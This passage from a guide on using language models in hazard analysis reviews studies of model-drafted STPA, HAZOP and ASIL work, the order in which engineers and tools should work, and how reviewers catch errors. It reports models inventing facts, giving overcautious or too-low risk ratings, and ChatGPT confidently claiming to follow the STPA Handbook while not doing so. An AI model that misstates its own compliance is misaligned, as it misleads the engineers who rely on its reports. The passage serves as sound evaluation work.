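Wu and colleagues tested this on nine models from 2026, and the results were poor. The best macro-F1 score for the ASIL was 0.261, from GPT-5.5. Macro-F1 counts rare classes as much as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. On controllability, these rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

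Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made the ratings worse. The models wrongly rated 14.9% of the events that needed an ASIL as too low-risk to need one, and the figure rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked for reasoning first. An engineer using LASAR should therefore be careful about trusting a rating just because it comes with a good explanation.

The benchmark covers only one malfunction, unintended drive force. Its correct answers come from company workshops, and each prompt included only three examples of how those workshops assign ratings. An engineer new to those companies might also disagree with some of the ratings. Despite these limits, the results are recent and bad enough that engineers should set the ratings themselves. Code can then look up the ASIL, and a model can generate arguments against a rating the engineer has already chosen.

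### Safety requirements

For each hazardous event, the later version of Nouri and colleagues' pipeline has the model write safety goals based on four strategies. These are to prevent the failure, avoid the situation, make the event easier to control, and reduce the harm. Applied to the overheating water heater, they might give:

- The controller shall not provide the enable signal when the tank water is at 90 °C or above.
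- Installers shall not fit the heater where small children can use the taps alone.
- The heater shall sound an alarm when the water is too hot, so that people can stay away from the tap.
- A mixing valve shall limit the temperature of the water at the tap.

The model writes four options, and the engineer chooses one or more of them. This division is sensible because the model can write all four in seconds, but the choice depends on what the company can build and what the rest of the system already does. In this example, she might reject the second option because it is impossible to enforce.

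The first version of the pipeline wrote each goal in a separate conversation, so the same requirement appeared several times in different words. The researchers added a step that searches the existing goals before proposing a new one. They also considered having the model remove irrelevant goals, but decided that it might remove relevant ones too, so they left the filtering to the engineers, even though it takes time. Leaving the filtering to engineers would be wise at most other steps too, because a reviewer can see a bad entry but usually can't see one that the model has deleted.

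### Formatting and tracing

Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could link hazards to losses in five examples from the *STPA Handbook*. The model agreed with the handbook on 66 of 75 possible links. In the other nine cases, it proposed a link that the handbook didn't have. The researchers think the handbook should have included some of these. For example, it didn't link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient.

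These results are encouraging, although the model may have seen the handbook in training. Extra links are also fairly easy to review, and a script can list any hazard that has no links.

Formatting can change what a requirement means, even though it looks like an even safer task to hand over. In automotive requirements, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" marks a recommendation. If a model tidies "the controller shall not provide the enable signal" into "the controller should avoid providing the enable signal", the sentence still reads well, but the supplier no longer has to comply.

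Rewording can also remove facts that a later step needs. Wu and colleagues gave a model a scenario in which the car ahead was 33 m away. The model described a collision on "a straight urban road" and left out the distance. The distance affects how much time the driver has to react, so an engineer who rated controllability from that sentence would lack important information. Nouri and colleagues also warn against rewording scenarios and malfunctions taken from company catalogues, because those entries usually have to stay as they are.

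### When the template makes the decision

A template can determine which hazards a team considers without anyone noticing. Tetteh and colleagues' tool offers starter packs of common losses, hazards and controllers for cars, medical devices, aircraft and industrial systems. The packs are meant to stop the model from inventing things, but they may also make it less likely to address whatever is unusual about the system.

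Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's brakes and a list of hazards. Some of the hazards, such as a satellite failing to collect data, belonged to other systems. Of the 50 loss scenarios GPT-4o wrote, 22 were about these hazards. The annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful, so reviewing individual entries didn't catch the problem with the list.

The last prompt in Nouri and colleagues' pipeline also affects what the experts review. It tells the model to group events by severity and by whether the function acted when it shouldn't have or failed to act when it should, so a swerve that comes too late has no group of its own. The model also picks the 20 events that the experts see. If it tends to miss a certain kind of event, it may also leave that kind out of the sample. The engineer should choose the sample or have a script draw it at random.

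For a team starting now, a reasonable division of the work would be:

| Step | Who does it | Check before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| System description | The engineer writes it, and the model asks questions. | Someone who works with the real system confirms the assumptions. |
| Losses and hazards | The engineer decides, and the model suggests additions. | The engineer compares the list with past incidents and with any template used. |
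| Control structure | The engineer draws it. | A colleague looks for people or devices that can change the system but aren't in the diagram. |
| Unsafe control actions | Code creates the slots, and the model fills them. | The engineer reads every entry, including each "not applicable", against the current hazards. |
| Causes | The model suggests them, and the engineer adds and removes some. | The engineer compares them with maintenance records and the actual equipment. |
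| Severity, exposure and controllability | The engineer rates them. | A second engineer rates a sample without seeing the first ratings. |
| ASIL | Code looks it up. | Someone tests the code against the table in the standard. |
| Safety requirements | The model drafts options, and the engineer chooses. | The engineer confirms that each choice covers the whole event and that someone can test it. |
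| Formatting | Code does it where possible, and the model does the rest. | Code flags changes to numbers, units, "shall" and "should", and the engineer reads every reworded sentence. |
| Tracing | The model suggests links, and the engineer approves them. | Code lists every item without a link. |
| Sample for expert review | The engineer chooses it, or code draws it at random. | The reviewer can see the full list and ask for other entries. |

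## Whether the engineer works before or after the tool

When an engineer and a model both work on the same step of an analysis, the order affects where the engineer starts. An engineer who lists the water heater's dangers before opening the tool starts from what she knows about the house. If she opens the tool first, she starts from its list and may never make her own.

In most published methods, the tool works before the engineer. Siddique calls this the "unexamined default" and argues that it can produce a worse analysis than an expert working alone. His mathematical model makes the argument's assumptions easy to see, but it contains some errors and unequal comparisons. Experiments on the order of work have had more mixed results.

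### Four arrangements

Siddique compares four ways for experts and a tool to share an analysis:

- In the draft-first order, the tool writes an analysis, and the expert reads all of it before adding anything.
- With separate analyses, the experts and the tool each work without seeing the others' results. A lead analyst then merges the lists, removes duplicates and settles conflicts.
- With the tool confined to auxiliary tasks, people do all the reasoning about safety. The tool formats documents, fills in templates and cross-references standards.
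- In the engineer-first order, the engineer finishes an analysis alone, then gives it to the tool and asks what is missing. She decides which suggestions to accept.

### How a draft could weaken its reviewer

Siddique thinks a draft weakens the engineer's review in four ways. One is framing, where the draft influences what the engineer counts as a hazard. If every row for the holiday house concerns overheating, she can easily think of another way for the heater to overheat, but she is less likely to think of frost.

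The engineer also has to divide her time between checking the rows and searching for missing ones. Checking tends to take most of the time because it has a clear end and visible progress, while a search may turn up nothing.

Even if she does think of frost, she may decide that it can't matter much, because the tool has processed far more safety analyses than she has and its output didn't include frost.

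The last mechanism is a shorter schedule. A manager who has seen the tool produce a draft in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis, which makes it harder for the engineer to look for anything the draft missed.

Siddique gives each mechanism a number for the fraction of the expert's ability that remains. Framing leaves her able to consider 0.8 of the possible failures, and checking leaves 0.3 of her effort for searching. She keeps 0.7 of her findings that the tool missed, and she has 0.6 of the normal time (for example, 24 hours instead of 40). He multiplies these to get 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, so a reviewer would have about a tenth of her usual chance of finding a hazard that the tool missed.

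Siddique says that he chose these numbers as plausible illustrations and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages below follow from his assumptions and are not research findings.

### The formulas

In Siddique's example, an expert working alone finds 85% of the safety issues in a system (h), and the tool finds 65% (t). The reviewer keeps a tenth of her ability (r). Q is the share of issues that the final analysis includes.

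In the draft-first order, the reviewer keeps everything the tool found. For each issue the tool missed, her chance of finding it is r × h:

Q = t + (1 − t) × r × h = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The reviewer has raised the tool's 65% to only 68%, but she would have found 85% alone.

For separate analyses, Siddique assumes that the searchers' results are linked for a share c of the issues (0.3), and that everyone misses a share m of those (0.4). That makes 12% of all issues invisible to everyone. Any other issue stays hidden only if all k experts and the tool happen to miss it. With three experts:

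Q = 1 − c × m − (1 − c) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − t) = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88

If the tool does only auxiliary tasks, the result is the expert's own 85% minus a small loss. The loss occurs when a task that looked like formatting turns out to involve a safety decision. Siddique puts the chance of such an error at 0.03 (e) and the share of issues it affects at 0.5 (g):

Q = h × (1 − e × g) = 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) = 0.84

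In the engineer-first order, she keeps her own 85%, and the tool can add some of what she missed. But seeing her analysis makes the tool less likely to look elsewhere, which removes a share w of its ability (0.3). She also accepts only a share a of its correct suggestions (0.7):

Q = h + (1 − h) × a × (1 − w) × t = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

### What changes when the numbers are checked

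A company might want to know how good a tool must be before the draft-first order stops doing harm. To find out, set the draft-first result equal to the expert's own share and solve for t:

t = h × (1 − r) / (1 − r × h) = 0.84

Siddique gives this formula but incorrectly states the answer as 0.74. A tool that finds 78% of issues would pass that threshold, but the final analysis would contain only 80% of them, fewer than the expert finds alone. With these assumptions, the tool has to be almost as good as the expert because the reviewer adds so little.

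The comparison between arrangements also changes with the number of experts and the time they have. These results all use Siddique's formulas and assumed values:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Issues found |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-first | One expert and the tool | 68% |
| Draft-first | Three experts and the tool | 73% |
| Separate analyses | Three experts and the tool | 88% |
| Separate analyses | Three experts, no tool | 88% |
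| Separate analyses | One expert and the tool | 84% |
| Tool on auxiliary tasks only | One expert and the tool | 84% |
| Engineer-first, full schedule | One expert and the tool | 90% |
| Engineer-first, schedule cut by 40% | One expert and the tool | 67% |

Siddique compares the 88% for separate analyses with the 85% for an expert alone, but reaching 88% takes three experts. Those three would find almost exactly as much without the tool, so the improvement comes from the extra people.

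By the formula for separate analyses, which includes blind spots, one expert and the tool find 84%, while one expert without a tool would find 78%, so the tool adds about seven points. The earlier figure for an expert alone is slightly higher, at 85%, because it leaves out those blind spots.

The 90% for the engineer-first order depends on the engineer having enough time. Siddique says that a shorter schedule also affects her initial analysis, but his formula leaves this out. If her manager cuts the schedule by the 40% that Siddique assumes for the draft-first order, she and the tool find 67%, about the same as in that order. A cut of more than about 8% brings the result below 85%. A company that switches to the engineer-first order but still expects most of the time savings may gain nothing.

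The engineer-first formula also leaves out shared blind spots, so its small lead over separate analyses is weak evidence that the engineer should go first. If one expert and the tool shared no blind spots, they would find 95% working separately.

None of the formulas counts false entries. Q is the share of real issues that the final analysis includes, so a tool that listed every possible failure would score 100%, however many of its rows were wrong. Siddique also assumes that the reviewer never deletes a correct row. This probably inflates the score of the draft-first order most, since the reviewer then has to check the tool's whole list, not just its additions to her own.

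Other assumptions probably make the draft-first order look worse than it is. Most of its apparent disadvantage comes from the low value for attention, which assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of her effort on searching finds only 30% as much as she would with her full effort. People usually find the obvious things early in a search, so the real loss may be smaller.

The 85% figure for the expert may also be too high. Each hospital team described earlier found only about 60% of the failures the two teams listed between them. If the expert finds 60% and nothing else changes, the draft-first order gives 67%, which is better than working alone, and the engineer-first order with a full schedule gives 73%.

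The model therefore supports a narrower claim than Siddique's, that the engineer should work before the tool if she has enough time and better knowledge of the system than the tool has.

### Experiments on who goes first

Siddique calls for experiments in which safety engineers analyse hazards under each arrangement. Until someone publishes one, the best evidence comes from other kinds of work.

Code review is probably the closest comparison. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted faults in small programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers started some reviews with comments from ChatGPT and did the others without help.

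Developers who started from ChatGPT's comments kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had pointed to. Developers without help commented on a much wider range of places. This fits what Siddique says about framing and attention, but it didn't lead to the large loss in his example. The developers who had ChatGPT's comments found more minor faults than those working alone, and the number of serious faults didn't differ significantly. With so few developers, the study could have missed a moderate loss.

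Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether people rely less on a machine if they have to decide first. In an online study, they showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

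When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the three slower designs together. But the slower designs didn't improve performance over all the questions. The researchers also found no significant differences among the three, so deciding first may have helped no more than a short wait.

The slower designs didn't fully protect people either. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Siddique cites this experiment to support separate analyses. The experiment supports hiding the tool's answer while people work, but it also suggests that the answer can still mislead them when they see it later.

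Experts doing their own job might behave differently. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with each X-ray, and eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. For the findings that experts were expected to agree on most, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. The order made little difference to agreement with the AI on critical findings, perhaps because the radiologists took more care with those.

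The radiologists who decided first rarely changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so they probably ignored some correct suggestions. In Siddique's engineer-first example, using the tool adds nearly five points. If the engineer accepted only 5% of the tool's correct suggestions, it would add less than half a point.

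This study also shows why false entries matter. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start missed slightly fewer real findings than the AI alone (16% against 18%), although the difference could easily be chance. They also reported more findings that weren't there. Their overall accuracy was lower than the AI's, even though they did slightly better by Siddique's measure.

The most recent evidence favours consulting the AI first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see GPT-4's analysis of written cases either before or after making their own. GPT-4 also compared its reasoning with theirs and pointed out disagreements.

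Doctors who worked alone first scored 75% on average before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

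A likely reason is that GPT-4 scored 87% by itself, compared with 75% for the doctors. In Siddique's example, the expert is better than the tool. If we put the trial's scores into his formulas and keep his other assumptions, the draft-first order also scores higher, 88% to 86%. The comparison is rough because the trial scored diagnostic reasoning rather than the share of issues found. But it suggests the best order depends on whether the expert or the tool is better at the task.

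The doctors were more willing than the radiologists to change their answers, and the changes usually helped. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors who had worked first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The AI's explanation of where it disagreed may have made its analysis easier to use, but the trial didn't test this separately.

### What the slower orders cost

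Separate analyses take the most work, because several experts have to do the whole job and somebody has to merge the results. Merging can take a while when people and models describe the same hazard in different words. Confining the tool to auxiliary tasks takes less work, but the team gets no help finding hazards and still has to watch for safety decisions hidden in formatting, such as a change from "shall" to "should".

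The experiments give mixed results on whether working before the tool takes longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, working first took 57 seconds longer per case, but that difference could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when they excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. A hazard analysis can take weeks, so writing one before opening the tool could add far more time.

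Having the tool draft first may save less time than it seems to. Tufano and colleagues also gave developers a list of every planted fault and presented it as the work of an AI. These developers still took as long as those working without help, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Drafting a whole hazard analysis involves more writing than reviewing code, so a tool could still save time there.

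People may also resist the slower orders of work. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar Sweden tried one tool that reviewed code upfront and another that helped only when asked. They generally preferred the upfront review, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This doesn't show that the upfront reviews were better. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong AI answers.

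Having the engineer work first can also make the tool less useful. Everett and colleagues found, in 58 cases, that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. The doctor's answer influenced the AI even when the AI was instructed to disregard it. A tool that has seen the engineer's table may likewise repeat her ideas when she needs new ones.

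The engineer can reduce this problem by saving her own list and then asking the tool for one in a new conversation, giving it the system description but not her list. She compares the two and writes down a reason for each suggestion she rejects, so that she can't just ignore them. After that, she can show the tool her list and ask what is missing. This combines separate analyses with the engineer-first order, and the extra run usually takes only minutes.

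### When the tool can go first

Siddique recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project. That seems sensible, because a draft does much less harm in some steps than in others.

Having the tool draft first is easiest to defend when the reviewer doesn't have to notice that a row is missing. This is true of filling in the slots for unsafe control actions once the engineer has drawn the control structure, and of formatting and tracing, where code can flag what the model changed or left out.

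Starting with the tool's draft is also reasonable if the tool has done better than the available engineers on similar systems. A company with only a junior engineer might get a more complete analysis this way, although the engineer would probably learn less.

Starting from the tool's draft is safer if another engineer does a separate analysis without seeing it. Having three engineers all start from the same draft is a poor substitute, because the draft could lead all of them to overlook the same hazard, such as frost.

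The engineer should normally work before the tool when listing losses and hazards, drawing the control structure, and looking for causes that depend on local knowledge. Looking for causes takes the longest, so if she can't cover the whole system, she could start with the causes of the most severe hazards and let the tool draft the rest.

An engineer who receives a finished draft can still do her own analysis first by listing the hazards she expects before she opens the file, using the system description and what she knows about the site. For the holiday house, she might write "frost in January" and then check whether the draft includes it.

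## Checking what the draft says

Once the engineer has listed the hazards she expects, she can open the draft and check whether its entries are true. She may spot some misstatements right away, such as a row that doesn't name a hazard. Others look fine until someone who knows the equipment works out what would happen.

### How many errors experts find

Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In early 2023, Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 questions about the three versions of their water heater. They labelled every word of the answers as useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. They found something incorrect in 46 answers (59%) and something useful in 50. Incorrect words made up 11% of the text for the simplest heater, 17% for the next and 36% for the most complex, which is still far simpler than most industrial systems.

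Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to look for unsafe control actions in an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. Two independent expert teams took part and checked the results. When the experts gave ChatGPT little more than the names of the system and the method, it missed some of the unsafe control actions listed in earlier human analyses. When they led it through the method one step at a time, it found all of those and added others. It did best when the experts also worked through each answer before asking the next question, though this approach took the most time.

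Qi and colleagues found no significant link between the complexity of the control structure and the proportion of correct entries, but only 5 of their 54 trials used the simplest structures, so they could easily have missed a link. A prompt that asked for each part of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct entries by about nine percentage points over a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, so a draft with fewer errors may also be less complete.

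The study appeared in 2025, but its experiments date from 2023, and both sets of results are now mostly of historical interest. Even recent publications often test older models. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini write HAZOP worksheets from the same piping diagram. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert-prepared worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. At those rates, a worksheet with 34 scenarios, about the average for Gemini, would contain 6 to 13 valid ones.

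A high similarity score is therefore poor evidence that a draft is right. "The valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" differ by one word but can lead to opposite results in the plant.

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from Wu and colleagues. Besides the risk ratings, they scored how well each model's descriptions of an automotive hazard matched the engineers' own, from 0 to 1. When the prompt didn't ask for written reasoning, all nine models scored above 0.95 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.2 for describing the hazardous event, that is, how the malfunction leads to harm in that situation.

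Another language model did this scoring, but its scores followed those of certified engineers fairly closely on a sample of 180 outputs. A low score can also mean that a description left out a detail, such as a slope or a slippery road, so the scores aren't error rates. Still, the pattern suggests that reviewers should spend more time on how an accident happens than on who gets hurt.

### Why these figures don't measure the review

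All of these studies measure the quality of drafts. A manager who wants to know how well her reviewers work needs their detection rate, the share of a document's errors that they find. If a draft contains 20 errors and the reviewer finds 12, the detection rate is 60%, but someone can calculate this only if they know about the eight errors the reviewer missed.

Diemert and Weber found 46 faulty answers, but nobody knows how many faults they overlooked. Their labels agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but they measured this after meeting to discuss their differences. They could also have agreed on an answer because both missed the same fault.

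The number of errors found can even mislead a manager about how well the review is working. Suppose the company switches to a better model, the next draft contains 5 errors, and the reviewer finds 1. The manager sees the count fall from 12 to 1 and correctly concludes that the drafts have improved, but she can't see that the detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%.

Using an engineer's analysis as the answer key doesn't solve this, because that analysis can be wrong too. The published braking analysis that Qi and colleagues used as a baseline includes the entry "No brake command provides a cause of a hazard." The entry omits when the car needs to brake, which is context the *STPA Handbook* requires. Scoring a model against this entry would count the same omission as correct and might count a better entry as wrong.

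Two papers for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium use similar designs. *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how system experts judged the coverage, accuracy and usefulness of a model's HAZOP of a portable water production system. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared model-written hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with the work of experienced engineers. She concludes that models can help with documentation, tracing and sharing knowledge but shouldn't replace expertise. Comparisons like these can help a team decide where to use a tool, but they can't show how many errors the team's reviewers would miss.

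### From obvious errors to hidden ones

The studies are more useful for showing what kinds of misstatement to expect. Format errors are the easiest to find. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the *STPA Handbook*, which he co-wrote, and asked for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards followed the handbook's format. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on STPA and on FRAM, a method that looks at how variations in everyday work can combine to cause harm. They found that ChatGPT kept to the requested format better than Gemini did.

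Fixing the format can make a wrong entry look right. After Thomas asked for the correct wording, ChatGPT offered "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly." The sentence now starts with the satellite, as it should, but it still describes a broken component rather than a state of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. A format-checking script would accept this entry, and only someone who knows the definition would reject it.

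Thomas needed 22 rounds of correction and about two hours to get two hazards from ChatGPT. He says a person learning STPA typically needs one to three rounds. ChatGPT changed only the words he pointed out and left the same misunderstanding elsewhere, while confidently stating that it was following the handbook. He thinks most of its wrong answers would have looked reasonable to someone without training in STPA. The test covered one system, using simple prompts and a 2024 model, so a newer model might need far less correction.

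A newer model still confused the details of a specialised method. Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator and then analyse how the operators might fail to deal with it. They asked for IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for estimating the chance of human error. The description of the accident was technically coherent. But two experts in the method found serious problems with the analysis:

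- It used the category "teamwork", where the method has "interteam coordination". These aren't the same, and operators typically don't need to coordinate with another team to handle this accident.
- It rated some influences on the operators as positive, but in this method an influence can only have no impact or a negative one.
- It treated cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure as separate events, although each affects the other and analysts commonly model them as one.
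- It skipped the timeline and the task analysis.
- It discussed the "dominant" failure modes before anyone had calculated a probability.

Hildebrandt and Arigi think the model mixed up several methods from its training data. An engineer who knew the reactor well but had never used IDHEAS-ECA could easily have accepted the result.

Invented facts are harder to find because the reviewer has to look outside the draft. The accident description included two pressure settings, 1,865 and 585 psi, which Hildebrandt and Arigi suspect may belong to different plant designs. Each number looks reasonable by itself, so the reviewer needs the plant's own documents to check it. Tetteh and colleagues warn that tools also cite safety standards that don't exist or don't apply. A reviewer can use a reference list to find out whether a standard exists, but has to read the standard to see whether it covers the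 system.

Better prompts may reduce such errors without eliminating them. The Chemical Engineer's *AI’s Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room* describes a week of work on the tool HAZOP.AI. The tool's results improved dramatically as the team adjusted the instructions, but it still sometimes proposed failures that weren't credible or drew conclusions that its information couldn't support.

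A wrong rating can be very hard to spot, because a single digit doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Wu and colleagues describe a car slowing down at 40 km/h as it approaches a junction, with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, crossing 33 m ahead. The engineers rated the event easy for drivers to control, which led to ASIL B, while a model rated it hard to control, which led to ASIL D, the strictest level.

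A reviewer can check this with quick arithmetic. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 11 m in one second of reaction time and needs roughly another 9 m to brake hard on a dry road. The malfunction in this case is unintended drive force, so stopping would take longer, but the driver still has a realistic chance. The model's overcautious rating could do harm by making the company spend time on strict requirements that it should have spent on a worse hazard.

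Ratings that are too low are more dangerous, and a model's overall accuracy can hide them. Qwen3.5-122B gave the right ASIL for 24% of events normally and for 53% when Wu and colleagues asked it to write out its reasoning first. But across all nine models, the same change raised the share of the benchmark's most serious events that they rated as not needing an ASIL from 10.8% to 39.2%. The models were probably rating more events as low-risk, which improves accuracy when many of the events are low-risk.

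Reviewers also need to be careful with ratings given in words. Diemert and Weber noticed that ChatGPT seemed to use "unlikely" and "no" to mean the same thing, so a reviewer shouldn't treat "unlikely" in a draft as an estimate of probability.

A safeguard that wouldn't work may be the hardest misstatement to find, because the reviewer has to understand both the cause and the equipment. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and lists weak safeguards among the recurring problems, along with hidden assumptions and generic or duplicate entries. In the worksheets that Lee and colleagues studied, most of the safeguards were procedures. A procedure can be a good safeguard, but "check the water temperature regularly" doesn't work when nobody is home to do it.

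For the water heater, the different kinds of misstatement might look like this:

| Misstatement | Example in a draft | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | An unsafe control action that just reads "overheating" | Run a script or compare it with the template. |
| Misused definition | "The temperature sensor fails" in the list of hazards | Ask someone who knows STPA. |
| Mixed-up methods | The HAZOP deviation "more temperature" in the list of unsafe control actions | Ask someone who knows both methods. |
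| Invented fact | "The element switches itself off at 95 °C", when it has no such switch | Check the documents or the heater itself. |
| Wrong rating | Scalding rated as minor in a house where toddlers take baths | Find out who uses the taps. |
| Safeguard that wouldn't work | A warning light in the cellar to protect people in the shower | Follow what would happen in the house. |

Hildebrandt and Arigi used reviewers who were experts in the method, while Fulford and colleagues used experts in the system. A project needs both kinds of expertise, because someone who knows only STPA could accept the switch that doesn't exist, and someone who knows only the heater could accept a sensor failure as a hazard. If no one person has both, two people should read the draft.

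### Checking one entry

A script can check the format of the whole draft before anyone reads it. For each remaining entry, the reviewer can then work through five questions in order:

1. **Source:** What supports this claim? Open the document and find the passage.
2. **Mechanism:** Would the cause really lead to the harm? Follow each step, with numbers if possible.
3. **Context:** When does this happen, and who is there?
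4. **Rating:** How bad is it? Decide before looking at the draft's answer.
5. **Safeguard:** If the cause has already occurred, does the safeguard still work?

The first question is much quicker to answer if the tool has to give a source for every entry. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend storing each statement with its evidence, assumptions and review status. They also want experts to look at the evidence before accepting an entry and to record the reason for their decision.

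Suppose the water heater in the holiday house has a setpoint of 60 °C, and the draft contains this entry:

| Part | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The temperature sensor's data sheet |
| Cause of UCA-1 | The sensor reads 35 °C too high, so the controller provides the enable signal while the tank water is already at 90 °C. |
| Context | Normal household use |
| Severity | Low, because people pull away from hot water |
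| Safeguard | The controller stops the enable signal when the sensor reads 85 °C. |

This entry looks good at first glance. It specifies the controller, the command and the state of the water, and it includes a safeguard.

The engineer opens the data sheet, which is real. It gives the accuracy of a working sensor as plus or minus 2 °C, but not how far off a faulty one might be, so the 35 °C figure has no support. She marks it as an assumption and makes a note to ask the manufacturer or look through repair records.

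Next, she traces the mechanism and finds that the draft has it backwards. If the sensor reads 35 °C too high, it shows 60 °C when the water is only at 25 °C. The controller then stops heating, and people complain about cold showers. A sensor that reads 35 °C too low causes overheating, because the controller keeps heating until the water reaches 95 °C. The error is easy to miss because a high reading and hot water seem to go together.

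She should correct the entry instead of deleting it, because a sensor that reads low is a real cause of UCA-1 and deleting the row could leave a gap. A wrong entry can also prompt a useful thought. Diemert and Weber say that reading ChatGPT's reasoning made them think critically and often led to further insights, even when those insights weren't in its answer.

She can't tell from "normal household use" who might be scalded, so she asks the owners and learns that they rent the house to families with small children and that the taps have no mixing valve.

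She then hides the draft's severity rating and chooses her own. She rates the severity as high because water at 95 °C can badly burn an adult before they pull away, and a small child in a bath may not be able to get out. If she had read the draft's reason first, she might have found it convincing, because people do pull away from hot water.

Finally, she assumes that the sensor is reading 35 °C too low and checks the safeguard. The sensor would show 85 °C only when the water was at 120 °C, so the controller would never stop the signal in time. The safeguard depends on the same sensor that caused the problem. It looked excellent in the draft because the draft had the sensor reading too high, which would trigger the safeguard early. An engineer who only changed "too high" to "too low" would have left in a safeguard that doesn't work.

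The corrected entry is:

| Part | Corrected entry |
|---|---|
| Source | None yet for the size of the error. The 35 °C is an assumption. |
| Cause of UCA-1 | The sensor reads too low, so the controller provides the enable signal while the tank water is already at 90 °C. |
| Context | Families with small children rent the house, and the taps have no mixing valve. |
| Severity | High |
| Safeguard | A separate cut-out with its own temperature sensor interrupts the power before the water reaches 90 °C. |

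She should also search the draft for other rows that mention the sensor, because the same mistake may appear in several of them. If she asks the model to correct those rows, she has to check the new versions in full. In Thomas's trial, ChatGPT fixed only what he pointed out and later stopped following some of the rules he had restated.

In tests by Tetteh and colleagues, models produced up to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Checking that many at five minutes each would take about 15 hours. An engineer who can't check them all in one session should start with those that could cause the worst harm. She has to pick them herself, because sorting the table by the draft's severity ratings would have put this entry near the bottom.

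## Searching for what the draft leaves out

The draft may still have gaps after the engineer has corrected every row. Suppose a new draft for the holiday house covers two hazards, scalding and a tank burst by pressure. For both, it recommends cooler water, with a setpoint of 40 °C. The engineer checks the rows and finds them correct, because cooler water makes both hazards less likely.

The draft doesn't mention bacteria. Legionella multiplies in water between roughly 20 and 45 °C, and people can get a serious lung infection from breathing in spray from a shower. Legionella grows well in a tank at 40 °C, so the measure that protects guests from scalds creates another hazard. The usual solution is to keep the tank hot and mix in cold water near the taps.

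A reviewer can check a misstatement against a data sheet, but if the draft never mentions that the water could be too cool, nothing on the page prompts her to consider it. Searching for omissions also has no clear end, unlike checking the rows.

People are poor judges of how much a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people evaluate a fault tree for a car that won't start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Some versions left out branches, which should have made "all other problems" look more likely. People hardly noticed the difference, and experienced garage mechanics were insensitive to it too. In a later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject did better but still didn't adjust enough.

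An expert's impression that a list is complete is therefore weak evidence that it is. Adding a row for "other hazards" probably won't help much unless someone is required to search for entries to put in it.

### Narrow questions produce gaps

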